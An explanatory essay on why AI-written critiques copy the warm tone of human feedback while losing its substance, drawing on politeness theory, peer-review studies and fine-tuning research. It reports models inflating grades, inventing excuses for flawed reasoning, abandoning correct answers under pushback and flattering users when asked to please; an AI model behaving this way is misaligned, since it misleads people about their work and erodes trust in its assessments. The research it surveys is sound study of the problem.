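# Why AI feedback can copy the tone of human criticism and lose its content

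## What a critique says and how it says it

A critique assesses a piece of work and identifies what is wrong, how serious it is, and what to change. Teachers write critiques of essays, and referees write them of scientific papers. Many people now ask for one from a language model instead, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes by predicting one word after another. The model's feedback often sounds like a considerate human reviewer's, with praise, a gentle move to criticism, some suggestions and encouragement. But it may leave out the work's most important fault, or mention it in a way that the author will overlook. Researchers have traced this problem to several stages of the models' training. They have also found cases in which models give more specific criticism than people do.

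Take a student's report on a school tutoring programme. The tutored pupils got higher marks than a comparison group, and the student concludes that tutoring raised marks. But the comparison group sat a harder test. Critique A runs to 25 words:

> *The comparison group sat a harder test, so the higher marks prove nothing about tutoring. Give both groups the same test and compare them again.*

Critique B runs to 90:

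> Thank you for sharing this thoughtful report. *Tutoring* is an important topic, and your enthusiasm for it comes through on every page. The introduction is clear and the charts are easy to follow. To take the work further, you might consider strengthening the methodology, perhaps by saying a little more about *how you compared the two groups*. A few more references could also help to place the findings in context, and the conclusion could be slightly shorter. Overall, this is a strong piece of work with real potential. Keep going!

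The italics mark the substance, the parts that depend on this particular report. The rest is wrapper: greeting, praise, hedges, transitions and encouragement that would fit almost any work. If the report were about school lunches instead, most of critique B would still make sense, but critique A would not.

Critique B comes close to identifying the fault, but a student could follow its advice exactly by adding a paragraph describing the comparison, and still leave the harder test in place. It also prioritizes badly, giving the comparison no more weight than the references and the length of the conclusion, and naming small faults but not the most serious one. A critique could be warm and still contain both sentences of critique A.

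*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the substance of a criticism into five parts: where the flaw is, what it is, which criterion it violates, how severe it is, and how to repair it. A comment like "strengthening the methodology" supplies a criterion and little else. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting deficient machine-written peer reviews, has a category for vague criticism like this, which gives no specific direction for improvement.

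Critiques are less useful for training when parts of them are missing. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on expert critiques of video captions, then repeated the training with critiques they had deliberately damaged. A model trained on the intact critiques picked the better of two captions 89.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67.2% when the critiques lacked suggested fixes, 56.6% when a needed correction was deleted, and 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing, when false points were inserted. Captions are easier to check than essays, but the experiment does show that suggested fixes are valuable in their own right.

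### Four failures that look alike

An author who receives critique B cannot tell what went wrong in producing it. The possible failures need different tests and plausibly different remedies.

| Failure | In the tutoring example | Test | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic did not notice the fault | It never connects the harder test with the marks | Ask outright whether the comparison is fair | Better reading and reasoning, or tools |
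| It noticed but did not say | It names the fault when asked outright, and omits it from feedback | Compare the two answers | Training or instructions that favour disclosure |
| It said so, but softly or deep in the text | "Say a little more about how you compared the two groups" | Ask readers what they now think is wrong | Plain wording, worst fault first |
| It inflated the verdict | It names the fault, then gives 9 out of 10 | Compare its marks with those of competent people | Calibration against those marks |

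Models miss flaws more often than their other abilities would suggest. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models maths solutions that reached the right answer through broken reasoning, such as missing or shuffled steps. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but even the best grader, Claude Fable 5, gave full marks to about 17% of the flawed solutions. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 48%.

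The models' written reasoning showed two ways they reached the same undeserved grade. The model either missed the flaw ("Blind Endorsement") or remarked on something odd and then invented an excuse for it ("Forced Rationalization"). GPT-6 Astra graded an answer that rested on a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". It called the jargon unnecessary, then credited the student with an equation the student had never written and awarded full marks.

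Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what happens inside a model, so Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In one open model, the probe separated sound from flawed solutions with about 89% accuracy when the model had graded them correctly. It did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted, so there may have been no suppressed signal of those flaws to bring out.

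*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares how seven models treat a false statement when they are asked directly whether it is true and when a request for study resources or academic papers assumes it is true. Models that could reject the statement when asked directly often let it pass in a request, though the size of the gap varied considerably between models. About 65% of the answers to requests contained some objection.

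Many of those objections were hard to find. Answers averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three pushed back, and 29% of all answers mixed objection with affirmation. In an accompanying study of 300 readers, English speakers who saw only indirect objections afterwards rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who saw an explicit refutation. German speakers responded similarly, but among Chinese speakers only affirmation followed by an indirect objection reliably shifted beliefs. Whether an objection is too soft therefore depends partly on the reader. These objections addressed factual errors in questions, and an author may read criticism of their own report differently.

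The text of a critique can be accurate even when its score is too high. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 35 models from that period, found that human raters scored the weakest answers near the bottom of the scale, while the models tended to score them higher. A reader who looked only at the score would be misled, however accurate the text was.

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or candour, can produce the last three failures. It explains the first only if trying to please the user keeps the model from looking, whereas inability can cause that failure on its own. To separate sycophancy from inability, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models multiple-choice questions and then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?"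 Dropping a right answer is sycophancy in the strict sense, while a model that drops a wrong answer didn't know the right one to begin with.

The overall rates did not show this difference. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 65% of trials on one set of questions, and nearly two thirds of those changes started from a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its answer in 52% of trials on another set, and fewer than half of those changes started from a wrong answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise reports that models change their answers more readily when the first one was wrong, but still abandon a fair number of correct ones.

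The two causes may not need different remedies. Pokharel and Agrawal tried four prompts against each kind of failure, and prompts that made the model reason first worked best against every kind. Matching the prompt to the failure improved on the best single prompt by at most 0.39 percentage points. But a prompt can only help a model use knowledge it has and can hardly supply what it lacks, so the result does not show that one kind of training would fix both.

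### How a model learns to write critiques

Training runs in stages, and each could shape wrapper and substance differently.

- In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. That text includes reviews, marked essays and forum comments.
- In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, it learns to predict example answers word by word. For a critic, the examples are finished critiques.
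- Developers then collect preference data: records of which of two answers a person, or a model standing in for one, judged better.
- A reward model learns from those records to give any answer a score.
- In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score higher.

Lan and colleagues trained a small existing chat model as a critic, using only the later stages of training. They gave it 32,100 critiques to imitate and used 19,700 pairs of better and worse critiques to train the reward model. GPT-4 did most of the judging in place of people.

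### Four ways to measure substance

Measuring whether a critique identifies the right fault is harder than counting its polite phrases. Researchers have four main methods, and a poor critique can pass each one.

In a planted-error test, a tester inserts a fault into a work and checks whether the critique finds it. The tester knows exactly what the fault is, but it may not resemble a real one. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on hardware code, twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 that the testers had inserted into the same designs. Inserted text can also be easy to spot. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), people read 50 planted contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them.

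The basic test also ignores false alarms, so a critic that objects to everything would do well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test, which used 100 errors in psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of every paper to check for false alarms. This check matters because the reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about a fifth of the correct designs.

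To measure **agreement with experts**, the tester matches the critique's points against an expert's list. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) scores the match with the standard formula $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the critique's points that match the list and recall $R$ is the share of the list that the critique covers.

Suppose an expert lists four faults in the tutoring report: the harder test, thin references, a long conclusion and an undefined term. Critique A contains only one point, the harder test, so $P = 1$, $R = 0.25$ and the score is 0.40. Critique B contains three points, two of which match the expert's list (the references and the conclusion), and its score is 0.57. Critique B scores higher even though it misses the harder test, which is the decisive fault, because the formula counts every point equally.

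The experts are also an uneven standard. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators assessed each piece of creative writing, and a model then merged their comments because they could be repetitive, contradictory or vague. Teo and colleagues object to scoring machine reviews by their likeness to human ones, and argue for testing whether the machine reviews find errors.

**Improvement after revision.** A good critique should improve the work when someone acts on it. Developers also use this improvement as a training reward. In *CriticEval*, models' revised maths and code answers passed 14.4% of the time with no critique, 13.0% with a critique the model had written itself, and 43.7% with a critique that people had checked. GPT-4 had drafted the checked critiques with access to the correct answers, so some of the gain may come from critiques that passed those answers along.

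A more fundamental problem is determining what made a text improve. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that a capable reviser may improve a text while ignoring the critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the same reviser, the critiques looked better but the revisions barely improved.

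A second attempt can improve a response even without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge preferred revisions made with user feedback to a single-stage baseline, by 51.0% to 37.6%, but preferred two-stage revisions made without the feedback to those made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. *Seq@K* (2026) documents revisions that reword a passage without fixing it, or fix the stated fault and break something that was right.

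**Judging the critique itself.** A person or a model can read the critique and grade it directly. Lan and colleagues sort each criticism into one of seven categories, each with its own penalty. The penalty is 5 for a false alarm, 4 for a wrong description or a wrong suggestion, 2 for a wrong criterion, 1 for a wrong severity or an unhelpful suggestion, and 0 for a correct and useful criticism. These penalties apply only to what the critic wrote, not to what the critic left out, so an empty critique would get a perfect score. Lan and colleagues also use a revision test to filter the results. *CriticEval* does include missed faults and missing suggestions in its error categories, and these were the most frequent failures in model feedback.

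*MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed inputs, scores detection first, then diagnosis, then the usefulness of the response. The separate scores at least show at which step a critique failed.

A model that grades critiques can also be wrong. In *CriticEval*, GPT-4's grades for critiques had a correlation of 66 out of a perfect 100 with human grades when it had a reference critique to compare against. Without one, the correlation was 47, compared with 79 for the average human.

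Fluent writing makes the task harder. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer model that cited a real geometry theorem to reject a correct answer of 17. The model under review then changed its answer to 7. Some judging prompts explicitly reward tone. One in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) lists a respectful tone, free of "condescension or harshness", as a criterion alongside accuracy. Under such a prompt, critique A could lose marks for the blunt phrase "prove nothing", while critique B would lose none for its tone.

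## How politeness hides judgements in the human examples

A model that learns to write critiques from human examples learns only from the finished text. A teacher may have noticed at once that the tutoring comparison was unfair and decided that the report deserved a low mark, then written critique B to spare the student. The critique includes the advice to "consider strengthening the methodology" but not the low mark. Human critiques are an incomplete record of what their writers thought. Linguists and psychologists have studied what is left out and how much of it a reader can recover.

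### Saving face

The best-known account of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who used the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, roughly a person's public self-image. Criticism threatens the listener's face, and it can threaten the speaker's too, since few people want to look cruel. The theory predicts that under such a threat people speak less directly and less efficiently, and sometimes untruthfully.

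Brown and Levinson distinguished four ways of handling the threat, and a teacher could use any of them on the tutoring report. Speaking *bald on record* means stating the criticism outright, as in "The comparison group sat a harder test." *Positive politeness* builds rapport by complimenting the listener or showing interest, as critique B does with its line about the student's enthusiasm. *Negative politeness* avoids imposing on the listener by using hedges and indirect phrasing, such as "you might consider". "Negative" doesn't mean critical here, so a hedged compliment counts too. Going *off record* means giving a hint that the speaker could later deny, such as "I wonder how the other group found their test."

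The compliment and the hedge are wrapper, while the hint at least points towards the test.

### How far people inflate feedback

Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017), in *Lying Because We Care*, measured how far feedback departs from private opinion by collecting both from 396 students. The students first rated a weak graduate-admissions essay in private. Half then read a message from the essay's supposed writer about a cousin's recent death, while the other half read one about grocery shopping. Everyone then rated the essay again, this time knowing that the writer would see the ratings and could use them to improve the essay and perhaps win a prize.

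The average rating rose from 26.0 to 29.7 out of 100, with a rise of 5.4 points among students who had read about the death and 2.1 points among the others. No group rated the essay twice in private, so rereading may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain the difference between the groups. Students who had read about the death cared more about sparing the writer's feelings. The message had no detectable effect on how much they valued honest feedback, so they may not have felt that they were giving up honesty to spare the writer's feelings.

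These changes are modest, and a mark of 30 is still bad. Inflation can also depend on who receives the feedback. *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (Jampol and Zayas, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants privately graded two poor essays, knowing the writers only by their initials. They then gave feedback over chat to "Sarah" and "Andrew". Sarah's grade went up by nearly a full letter and she received more positive comments, while Andrew's grade showed no statistically detectable change. The same positive comment can therefore reflect different private grades, depending on who receives it.

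Scientific peer review allows the same comparison in a natural setting, because many journals let referees write to the editor in confidence. *Transparency in peer review* (O'Brien, Artino and colleagues, 2021) examined 358 reviews submitted to one medical education journal, where authors did not learn the referees' names. In 17 (20%) of the 86 reviews that recommended rejection, the referee told the editor something that the authors did not hear. One referee told the editor, "We find this manuscript not suitable for publication," while offering the authors a series of suggestions. Another told only the editor that the findings were not meaningful.

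O'Brien and colleagues conclude that most referees are open with authors, and their 80% consistency rate is real evidence against the idea that human critics routinely hide their views. But that figure includes 38 reviews with no confidential comments, which the researchers counted as consistent. Among the 48 reviews that did have comments to the editor, 35% contained something extra, though some of it had nothing to do with the manuscript's quality. The comparison also can't detect doubts that a referee kept from both the authors and the editor. Journals often withhold the referee's recommendation from authors, so even a frank review can reach them without its verdict.

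### A formula for polite speech

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned the theory of face into a mathematical model. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann wants to inform him and to make him feel good, and she also wants to come across as a person who cares about both. Each remark she could make gets a score:

$$U_{\text{total}}(w;s;\omega;\phi)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(w;s)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(w)+\omega_{\text{pres}}U_{\text{pres}}(w;\phi)-C(w)$$

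- $w$ is the remark, and $s$ is the true state, meaning the rating that Ann privately thinks the poem deserves.
- $U_{\text{inf}}(w;s)=\ln P(s\mid w)$ measures information. $P(s\mid w)$ is the probability that Bob assigns to the true rating after hearing the remark. The logarithm is 0 if he is certain of it, and becomes more negative as he becomes less sure.
- $U_{\text{soc}}(w)=\mathbb{E}[V(s)]$ measures kindness. It is the average value to Bob of the ratings he might infer from the remark, where $V(s)$ is the value of a rating and here equals the rating itself.
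- $U_{\text{pres}}(w;\phi)=\ln P(\phi\mid w)$ measures self-presentation. $\phi$ is the mix of motives that Ann wants Bob to see in her, from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only information), and $P(\phi\mid w)$ is the probability he gives to that mix after hearing her.
- $\omega_{\text{inf}}$, $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ and $\omega_{\text{pres}}$ are the weights Ann puts on the three goals, and they add up to 1.
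- $C(w)$ is a cost that rises with the length of the remark.

Ann is more likely to pick a remark with a higher score, but she doesn't always pick the highest. Her probability of choosing a remark is proportional to $\exp(\alpha U_{\text{total}})$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes her more likely to pick the one with the highest score.

To illustrate the trade-off, consider a cake that Ann privately gives one star out of five. For simplicity, we ignore self-presentation and length, weight information and kindness at 0.5 each, and assume that Bob takes words literally and considers every rating they fit equally likely. "Terrible" fits only one star, while "not amazing" fits anything from one to four.

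| Remark | Bob's chance of inferring one star | Information | Kindness (average stars) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 1 | $\ln 1 = 0$ | 1 | $0.5(0)+0.5(1)=0.50$ |
| "Not amazing" | 1/4 | $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$ | 2.5 | $0.5(-1.39)+0.5(2.5)\approx 0.56$ |

Ann slightly prefers "not amazing", although a literal listener would have only a one-in-four chance of inferring her actual opinion from it. She would prefer "terrible" if she raised the weight on information from 0.50 to just above 0.52, or if the penalty for the extra word in "not amazing" were more than about 0.06.

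A listener can infer more by considering what else Ann could have said. Suppose "good" fits four and five stars. If Ann had thought the cake worth four, "good" would have scored 1.90 and "not amazing" still only 0.56, so she would probably have said "good". Her choice of "not amazing" is evidence against four stars, though Bob still can't tell whether she meant one, two or three. In the full model, the listener also reasons about whether Ann was just being nice.

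Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each person read twelve scenarios that gave the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and said whether she wanted to inform, to be kind, or both. They then chose what she would say from eight remarks, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the performance was bad and the speaker had both goals, people chose remarks like "It wasn't terrible". The model with all three goals explained the choices at least 50,000 times better than any version with fewer.

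The fitted weights suggest that much of the softening is for the speaker's own benefit. When the speaker had both goals, the weight was 0.54 on self-presentation, 0.36 on information and only 0.11 on making the listener feel good. Even when the instruction was only to inform, self-presentation had a weight of 0.62. If teachers and referees resemble these participants, they may hedge their feedback more to look fair-minded than to be kind to the author. However, the participants were predicting what a fictional speaker would say from a short menu, and someone writing a review has far more ways to phrase a judgement.

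Readers outside the laboratory often fail to infer the critic's judgement. Schaerer and Swaab (2019), in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, surveyed 173 managers and 566 employees at a non-profit organisation. The employees took their appraisals to be more positive than the managers expected, and the gap grew as the feedback got worse. Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, call this an illusion of transparency because the managers thought they had been clear. The gap disappeared when Schaerer and Swaab warned a group of business students playing managers that employees would probably see the evaluation differently. So human feedback sometimes leaves out judgements that the critic meant to include.

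### Language models given the same choices

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues gave Yoon's scenarios to language models in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025, revised 2026). The prompt gives the speaker's opinion of a cake, poem or presentation as one to five stars, and the model picks one of the eight remarks. The researchers then estimated the weights $\omega$ and the projected mix $\phi$ that best explain many such choices. These estimates describe a pattern of choices and don't establish that a model has motives like Ann's.

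Without any instruction about goals, the commercial models tended to favour information. Letting them reason before answering strengthened this tendency, raising $\phi$ by about 0.23 with a low reasoning budget and 0.21 with a medium one. The two increases did not differ significantly. With a low budget, the weight on information itself also rose for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but there was no detectable rise for Google's.

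Instructions moved the models in the expected directions, and further than the same goals move people. When told to be informative, the models projected far more concern for information than people do. When told to make someone feel good, they shifted towards projecting kindness, while the weights on actually informing and pleasing the listener stayed low. Murthy and colleagues regard that combination as a signature of sycophancy. It became more pronounced once the models had a small reasoning budget, so reasoning can reinforce a request for flattery as well as a habit of candour. These results don't show whether an instruction to be blunt also improves the content of a critique.

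To see where these tendencies come from, Murthy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of preference data with two training methods. Training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that stresses instruction-following and truthfulness, led to a higher weight on information than training on HH-RLHF, a human dataset that emphasizes harmlessness more. But the two models still differed from each other whichever dataset they trained on, and most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The researchers tentatively conclude that the starting model and its pretraining text may matter more than the feedback dataset.

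However, the starting models had already gone through instruction tuning, so their differences could come from that stage as well as from pretraining. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) provides better evidence because it tests models on Yoon's original task both before and after instruction tuning. The correlation with human choices rose from 0.65 to 0.66 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 0.66 to 0.73 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Much of the human pattern was there before anyone trained these models to be polite assistants, as one would expect if they had picked it up from ordinary human writing.

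The models' choices only partly matched people's. When the goal was purely to inform and the performance was poor, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes chose softer remarks. The models also tended to choose the same remark every time, even when people's choices varied.

Zhao and Hawkins then removed the menu and collected short free responses to the same scenarios from 156 people and three models. Phrases like "wasn't terrible" were a small part of politeness. Of 1,248 responses, 527 described the work with the kind of adjective phrase Yoon had studied, and only 35 of those used negation. When the rating was low, the models often paired a compliment with a suggestion, as critique B does.

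People and models differed most in their hedging. As ratings rose, people gave more compliments and hedged less. Models also gave more compliments, but they kept hedging even when the speaker loved the work. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners will take hedged praise as a sign of hidden disappointment. Listeners might also make the opposite mistake and overlook a low opinion. People hedge less when they are pleased, so a hedge from a person suggests a low opinion, but it is weaker evidence if the critic hedges everything.

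Evaluators still preferred the models' responses to the human ones in 66% of comparisons. Zhao and Hawkins could not identify why, but guess that the evaluators may have picked whichever response sounded nicer.

The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Murthy and colleagues used GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although one passage of their paper lists the non-reasoning Claude model as 3.5. The free responses came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Current models may well have different weights.

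### What a learner can copy

None of these studies compared a critic trained on polite feedback with one trained on frank feedback, so the effect on training is an inference. A colleague who hears Ann call a cake "not amazing" can consider what she would have said of a better one, and perhaps remember that she never says anything harsh. A model in training learns to predict the words of the remark. If nothing nearby records the rating, the model can learn when such words tend to appear without learning the judgement that produced them, and may then copy the softening without making a judgement of its own.

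Online reviews usually come with a star rating, so a model could learn from them which phrases go with one star and which with five. That may be part of why large models do well on Yoon's task. The loss should be worse where comments circulate without a rating, as with a referee's report whose recommendation only the editor saw.

That task also doesn't test the harder part of criticism, which is forming an opinion, because the prompt supplies the opinion and the model only has to phrase it. A model reading the tutoring report has to form the opinion itself. Even an expert reading critique B could probably tell only that the teacher had a low opinion of the report, not why.

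## Why copying written critiques teaches the phrasing first

Supervised fine-tuning on critiques trains a model on pieces of work, such as the tutoring report, each paired with a critique that a person wrote. The model receives the report and goes through the critique one word at a time. Before each word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the report and the critique so far. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a little more probability to the word the person wrote.

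The quantity that training lowers is called the *loss*:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the report, $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the human critique, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the words before it, and $T$ is the critique's length. A word that the model was certain of adds 0 to the loss. A word that it gave a 14% chance adds about 2, and a word that it gave a 2% chance adds about 4. (Models actually predict tokens, which can be parts of words, but whole words are enough to follow the argument.)

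The sum splits into one part for the wrapper words and another for the substance words:

$$L=\sum_{t\in\text{wrapper}}-\ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;+\sum_{t\in\text{substance}}-\ln P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Every word has the same weight. "Thoughtful" in critique B counts for as much as "harder" in critique A, and a true criticism counts for no more than a false one. (A reward can depend on whether a criticism is right, and the developers of a critic called RefCritic compared imitation with training of that kind.)

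A teacher trying to spare a student's feelings might write a 100-word critique with 80 words of wrapper and 20 of substance. Suppose that before training, the model's average loss is 2.0 on a wrapper word and 4.0 on a substance word. The total loss is then $80(2.0)+20(4.0)=240$, of which 160 comes from the wrapper. These numbers are invented, but they show where training can reduce the loss most.

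| What the model learns | Words affected | Loss per word | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper | 80 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 120 |
| Stock complaints | 20 | 4.0 → 3.0 | 20 |
| To read the fault from the work | 20 | 3.0 → 1.5 | 30 |

Stock complaints are criticisms that suit many works, such as a request for more references. A model can learn how often critics make them without reading the report. So only 30 points of the 170-point drop, or about 18%, reflect any judgement of the work. A developer watching only the total would see it fall from 240 to 100 before the model had learned to find any faults.

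Reading the fault and learning the wrapper each save 1.5 points per word. The imbalance arises because there are four times as many wrapper words as substance words. If the critique had 20 wrapper words and 80 substance words, with the same losses per word, reading the fault would account for 120 of the 230 points saved, or 52%. Blunter examples would therefore shift the training towards substance even if the critics who wrote them were no more perceptive.

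Predicting the substance words also takes less judgement than it seems to, because during training the model always sees the human critic's earlier words. After "The comparison group sat a harder", a model that had ignored the report could still guess "test". Most of the judgement lies in the first word or two that commit the critic to a particular fault. When the model later writes a critique by itself, it has to choose those words itself.

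The order in which a model learns things depends on difficulty as well as on this arithmetic, and the phrasing around a criticism is easier to learn because it recurs. Thousands of critiques thank the author, so thousands of examples train the model to do the same, while the harder test appears in only one.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured this difference in worked examples where a model chooses a software tool to meet a user's request. They took 1% of the examples and shuffled the answers so that each stood beside the wrong request, much like moving critique B from the tutoring report to one about school lunches. They then trained a model on the mismatched pairs. The model could still learn phrases like "Based on the user's request", but not which tool suited the request. They classified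 words as boilerplate if their loss fell after this training, and as reasoning if it didn't.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss stayed higher on the reasoning words than on the other words. Ye and colleagues then gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss at the time. This raised average scores on four tests of tool use from 52.5 to 59.3 for Llama 3 8B, and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Treating all words alike had therefore left these models less capable than they could have been.

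The same fix may not work as well on critiques. It needs boilerplate that changes little from example to example, and the wording of thanks and encouragement varies more between critiques than headings do between software logs. The method would still probably classify "add more references" as boilerplate, which seems right.

### Judgements that the model has no way to reach

A critique may also point out a fault that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose the tutoring report never mentions the harder test, and the teacher knows about it only because she set it. Since the model is given only the report, it can't lower its loss on the words "harder test" by reading more carefully. It can do so by memorizing this report or by becoming more likely to claim, in general, that a test was harder. Referees also use outside knowledge, such as an earlier paper they remember or a calculation they reran, and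 their reviews don't always say so.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) shows how much such knowledge matters. In the study, an expert model criticized the actions of smaller models, which then trained on the critiques. The expert could see the reference solution, the user's scenario and the evaluation criteria, which the smaller models never saw. When the researchers withheld this information from the expert, the success of the trained models fell by 7.5% on average. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions on what counts as an error with minimal ones reduced it much less, so the quality of the critiques depended mainly on what the expert knew about the task.

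The smaller models benefited from critiques based on facts they couldn't see, so hidden information is not always harmful. But they were learning to act better, whereas a model learning to write such critiques would have to produce the hidden facts itself. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks it. The review proposes that the extra information is safe if the copy can reconstruct it from its own input, and harmful if the copy has to presuppose or memorize it. In one set of experiments covered by the review, extra information lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped ordinary instruction-tuned models.

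By that standard, critique A is a good training example if the report includes both tests in an appendix, because the model could learn to compare them. If the report leaves the tests out, the same critique teaches the model to make accusations it can't support.

A fault can also be visible in the work but beyond the model's ability to recognize. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that models respond to such examples by learning a "blind guess", the one set of answer probabilities that does best across all of them:

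$$G^{*}=\arg\min_{G}\sum_{i\in U}\ell(G,a_i)$$

$U$ is the set of training examples that require knowledge the model lacks, $a_i$ is the target answer in example $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. The guess $G$ is a single distribution over answers, the same for every question, and $G^{*}$ is the guess with the lowest total loss over $U$. In supervised fine-tuning, $G^{*}$ gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in $U$.

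Suppose a model can't recognize the faults in 100 reports. Human critics objected to the methodology in 50 of them, the references in 30 and the length in 20. The model's best guess for each report is then to give those objections probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. A broad word like "methodology" is also a safer guess because it fits a harder test, a small sample and a missing comparison group equally well.

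Kang and colleagues tested the idea on questions with short answers, for which they could measure the whole distribution of answers. They gave Llama 2 7B multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU dataset and measured how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the model did on it. They then prepared two training sets for fine-tuning the model. In both, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but in the second they were half B and half C.

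Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even split over the four answer letters, and the second drifted towards B and C. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have caused the difference.

In a second experiment, which used trivia questions from TriviaQA, which questions had "I don't know" as their training answer mattered more than how many did. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not limited to unfamiliar questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity.

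The errors in longer texts matter more for critics. After ordinary fine-tuning on plot summaries, only 45% of the facts in the model's own summaries were true. The model gave about as much detail for obscure titles as for famous ones. It described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet programme, as the story of a small yellow dog. Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for false facts, and took care that the reward model did not overrate unfamiliar claims. The share of true facts rose to 80%, and the summaries of obscure titles became less informative.

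An AI critic trained on specific human criticisms that it can't derive may invent specific faults, while one trained to avoid false accusations may give only general advice like "strengthening the methodology". Kang and colleagues didn't study critiques, though, and they note that many real requests are only partly unfamiliar, a case their account doesn't describe well.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) supports the basic mechanism in newer models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B on answers cut down to what each model already knew. Keeping only the claims that the model could recall consistently before fine-tuning reduced factual errors the most. But applying the same filter to critiques would delete the observations that the model could not have made itself, and those may be the reason for copying an expert.

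*PRISM* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model can give a generic but plausible answer even when it has the relevant knowledge, because fine-tuning on facts it holds only weakly can suppress the cues specific to a subject. This would mean that some vague critiques result from training rather than inability.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that models often learn more from answers written by models than from answers written by people, particularly on reasoning tasks. They attributed part of the advantage to familiarity, because the models had a lower loss on the model-written answers even before training on them. A developer who switches to machine-written critiques gets examples that are easier to learn from, but those examples leave out any faults the machine critic misses.

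### Sounding right before being right

In 2023 several groups tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way, using conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

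But on tests with known answers, such as exam questions, factual questions and programming problems, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse, even when Gudibande and colleagues trained them on more conversations. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and an imitation both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation's was wrong throughout.

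The crowd workers lacked the expertise and time to catch such errors. An author reading a critique of their own report knows the report better than a crowd worker would, but this mainly helps them recognize false criticisms, and helps much less with noticing faults the critique leaves out.

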